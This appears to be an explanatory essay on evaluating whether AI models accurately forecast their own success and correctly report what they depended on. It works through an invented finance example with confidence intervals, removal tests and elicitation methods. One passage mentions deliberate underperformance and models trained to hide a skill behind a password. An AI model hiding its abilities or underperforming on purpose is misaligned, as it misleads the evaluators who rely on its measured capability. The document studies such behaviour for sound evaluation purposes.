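The evaluator also has a percentage forecast for every task. For each one, the evaluator averages the five forecasts and subtracts the share of attempts that succeeded. A's forecasts average 63% and its success rate is 60%, so its mean overconfidence is 0.03. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.28 across the 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is

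0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.28 / √200 = 0.03 ± 0.04,

or from −1 to 7 percentage points. B forecasts 81% and succeeds 59% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.35, its overconfidence is 22 points, with an interval from 17 to 27. The formula uses 200 and not 2,000, because ten attempts at the same task are not ten independent tests of how well the model forecasts. If many tasks share a document, even 200 is too high, and the evaluator should treat each document's tasks as a group.

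To test the stated reasons, the evaluator picks 80 tasks that each model reliably solves and for which it named something removable that it relied on. The evaluator then removes that thing and counts the dependency as confirmed if the model succeeds at least five fewer times out of ten.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | 14% | 63% |
| Mean overconfidence | 3 points | 22 points |
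| Removing the named item lowers success | 24 of 80 (30%) | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| Removing another item lowers success | 20 of 80 (25%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |

Suppose the evaluator had decided in advance that a model passes on claims if overclaiming is below 20% and mean overconfidence is below 10 points. It passes on reasons if removal tests confirm at least 70% of the dependencies it states. Model A passes on claims but fails on reasons, and model B passes only on reasons. The items A names are hardly more likely to matter than the items it doesn't name.

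In a typical failure, A calculates a firm's revenue growth correctly and reports that it needed the search tool to find the sales figures. It still succeeds 9 times out of 10 without search, but only once in 10 tries when the evaluator deletes the sales table from the attached report. B would have named the table as its source. If the company relied on A's explanation, it might keep paying for search and stop attaching reports, and would then get wrong answers from a model whose claims had been reliable until then.

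Naming one item is a crude test, because a task may depend on several. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, score a model's full list of the conditions it used. If R is the set of items the model reports and G is the set it needed, the score is

F1 = 2 × (number of items in both R and G) / (items in R + items in G).

If the task needs the sales table and the code tool, and the model reports the sales table and search, the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. In *AwarenessBench*, G comes from the design of the problem, so a model can lose points for honestly reporting an unusual method. An evaluator can instead base G on what the tested model needed by removing each item in turn.

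### Which control answers which doubt

Someone could still doubt almost every number in the example. The table lists the main doubts about A, the control that addresses each one, and an invented result.

| Doubt | Control | Result for model A |
|---|---|---|
| Any assistant would get the same forecast | Ask how likely "a capable AI agent" is to succeed | AUROC 0.92, against 0.93 when asked about itself |
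| An outsider could forecast as well | Give model B the same prompt and ask it to forecast A's success | AUROC 0.91 |
| The result was luck | Run every task ten times | 9 of the 12 overclaimed tasks never succeed |
| The wording produced the claim | Compare the five versions | Overclaiming ranges from 11% to 18% |
| The grader expected a certain result | Hide the model's name, its claim and the condition from the grader | 1 of 100 marks changes |
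| Removing anything would disrupt the model | Remove an item it did not name | Success falls in 25% of tasks |

The first two rows show that A's claims are accurate but give little sign of self-specific knowledge. Most of the information A needs is in the task and the list of tools, which any capable model can read. A researcher studying introspection should also calculate a confidence interval for the 0.01 difference between the two scores in the first row. One way is to draw 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing duplicates, recalculate both scores, and repeat the process thousands of times. Blandfort and Pawar used the same kind of resampling, with 10,000 draws, to compare two ways of predicting the same behaviour.

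Repeated runs matter most for items the model fails. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single failed item may come from an unlucky output, an ambiguous question or a program that misread the answer. The last two causes will recur on every run, so the evaluator should also read a sample of the failures.

A person or language model marking written answers needs blinding, but a program that compares numbers does not. Blandfort and Pawar used the same model to grade everything that needed judgement except its own behaviour, which a second model graded. When a question offered two options, they swapped the order on half the runs, because a model may favour whichever comes first. They also chose their prompts using one set of conditions and reported results from another. In the finance example, the evaluator could use 40 spare tasks to settle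 the wording of the questions.

Results from removing a tool are also hard to interpret because tools can affect answers even when the model doesn't use them. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) found that models failed to answer some questions outside a tool's function just because the tool was available. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers, though models then used the tool somewhat less when they needed it. The paper recommends running the same questions with no tools. If A does better without search on questions that never needed it, its claim to depend on search is wrong in a way that simply removing search might not reveal.

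### What "can" means

A claim such as "I can do this" is neither true nor false until someone specifies how often the model must succeed, with what help and in how many attempts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. Evaluators can observe only performance in a test, so they have to infer competence from it.

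The evaluator must decide how often a model has to succeed at a task to count as able to do it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one close to zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one, above which the model solves the task dependably. Between them are tasks that the model sometimes gets right. A yes-or-no question about one of these tasks forces the model to round its success rate up or down, and an evaluator might round the other way. The answer also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Saying that it can do the task is fair if someone can recognise the right answer among the ten, but misleading if nobody can.

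Stating the threshold in the question helps, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. A model that succeeds 70% of the time will still get at least 8 out of 10 in about 38% of tests. With forty runs and a cut-off of 32, this falls to about 11%. The percentage forecasts need no cut-off and so avoid the problem, which is a good reason to collect them too.

The word "you" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the model alone or the model with its harness. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies weak models in a harness built by a stronger model, where performance can improve without any change to the network. A model may therefore misjudge what it can do alone but be right about what it can do in a good harness. The question should say "you, with these tools and these limits", and if the evaluator improves the harness halfway through the test, the earlier forecasts no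 longer apply.

### When the test gets too little out of the model

If a model claims it can do a task and then fails, the claim may be wrong or the test may be flawed. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to improve a model's performance, including better prompts, access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies criticise one another. According to the institute, research has found gains comparable to using 5 to 20 times as much computation in training. Its checklist includes a suitable baseline, a pilot study and a search for glaring failures, such as a model that never uses a tool properly.

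The answer format can reverse a result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found that training had made models 3.0 percentage points worse at commonsense questions. When its researchers asked the same 300 questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, so they withdrew the original finding. But requesting only the letter worked poorly for logic questions, on which the untrained model scored 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The best prompt can also differ between models. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) notes that a good prompt for GPT-4o is not necessarily a good one for GPT-5, so giving A and B identical prompts may favour one of them.

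A model may also have an ability that ordinary requests never bring out. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three models and found none in which coincidence or the supernatural solved the problem. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials. One person did all the marking, and listing examples is easier than building a story around one, so the result is only an illustration. *The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation methods more directly, by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password and then trying to bring it out without the password. Deliberate underperformance would also make a model's measured capability too low.

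The opposite mistake is to give so much help that the model no longer does the task. *STaD* (2026) raised scores on all three of its benchmarks by supplying models with intermediate steps, but it treats the gains as a sign of which steps the models could not do alone. In the finance test, it would be fair to show the model a worked example from another firm's accounts, but not to tell it this year's sales total.

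For these reasons, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers it particularly hard to establish that a model lacks a capability. Ten failures show only that the model did not succeed under the conditions tested. An evaluator who tries harder to get A to solve the 12 tasks it overclaimed should make the same effort on the 72 tasks that A correctly said it could not do, because retesting only the 12 would bias the result in A's favour. If better prompts make 3 of the 12 and 9 of the 72 solvable, and A's claims don't change when the evaluator asks again with those prompts, overclaiming falls from 14% to 9 / 72 = 13%, while underclaiming rises from 7% to 17 / 128 = 13%.

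### Forecasts that come too late

Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a short task before forecasting, but some products don't allow this. When hidden reasoning can't be turned off, the evaluator can measure how serious the problem is by asking for the answer itself in a new conversation, with no tools and the same reasoning allowance. If the model gets it right, its forecast on that task could have been based on a finished answer and belongs in a separate group.

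In the finance test, the model can see the task when it forecasts its own performance but can't open the attached report, so it can't finish most tasks early. Nothing similar stops it from answering general knowledge questions early, even with reasoning off.

Mixing estimates made before answering with those made afterwards would distort the results, perhaps in an unexpected direction. According to Barkan and colleagues, two earlier studies found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before. Evaluators who borrow a design therefore need to know when it asks for the estimate. *AwarenessBench* asks models whether they know how to solve a problem after they have answered it, and compares their replies with whether they were right. The resulting score measures how well a model judges its own work, so the finance department could not use it to decide which tasks to hand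 over.

### Removing something the model can replace

A weakness of the removal test is that it shows whether the model needed an item, not whether the model used it. If A says it used the search tool but still succeeds without it, A's claim may be wrong, or A may have used search when it had the tool and found another way to do the task without it.

Substitutes are common enough to plan for. At the rate Cheng and colleagues found, an evaluator with 50 missing-tool tasks should expect two or three to have another tool that works. A model may also answer from memory, which an evaluator can't detect by checking the list of tools. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases that they had counted as completed despite the missing tools, and in 91 of them the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks.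 It is unclear how often those answers were right, because each model's count of completed tasks matches the number of tasks on which it merely carried on (both are 678 for Qwen3.5-9B, for example).

A model may be able to do a task that people have labelled impossible. The worked example therefore runs the 50 missing-tool tasks like any others instead of assuming that the models will fail them. Each model solved 6, and if it claimed it could do any of those 6, that claim counts as correct.

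Corrupting an item can show that a model uses it even when removing the item does not. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, measures success on a task when the task's prerequisites are left alone, when correct ones are supplied, and when false ones are supplied. The same method can test whether a model uses what it says it depends on. The evaluator has the search tool return a sales figure of £4 million instead of £5 million. If A's growth rate now matches the false figure, A was using search, even though it could have managed without it. If A gives the right answer, the result is less clear, because A may have ignored the search result or compared it with the report and rejected it. The log and A's written reasoning may help the evaluator tell which happened.

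Suppose the evaluator does this for the 56 dependencies A claimed that removal did not confirm, and A's answers follow the false information in 12 of them. The number of A's stated reasons with some support rises from 24 to 36 out of 80, or 45%. A still fails on reasons, but 12 of the reasons it seemed to have invented were accurate reports of information it had used and could have replaced with other information.
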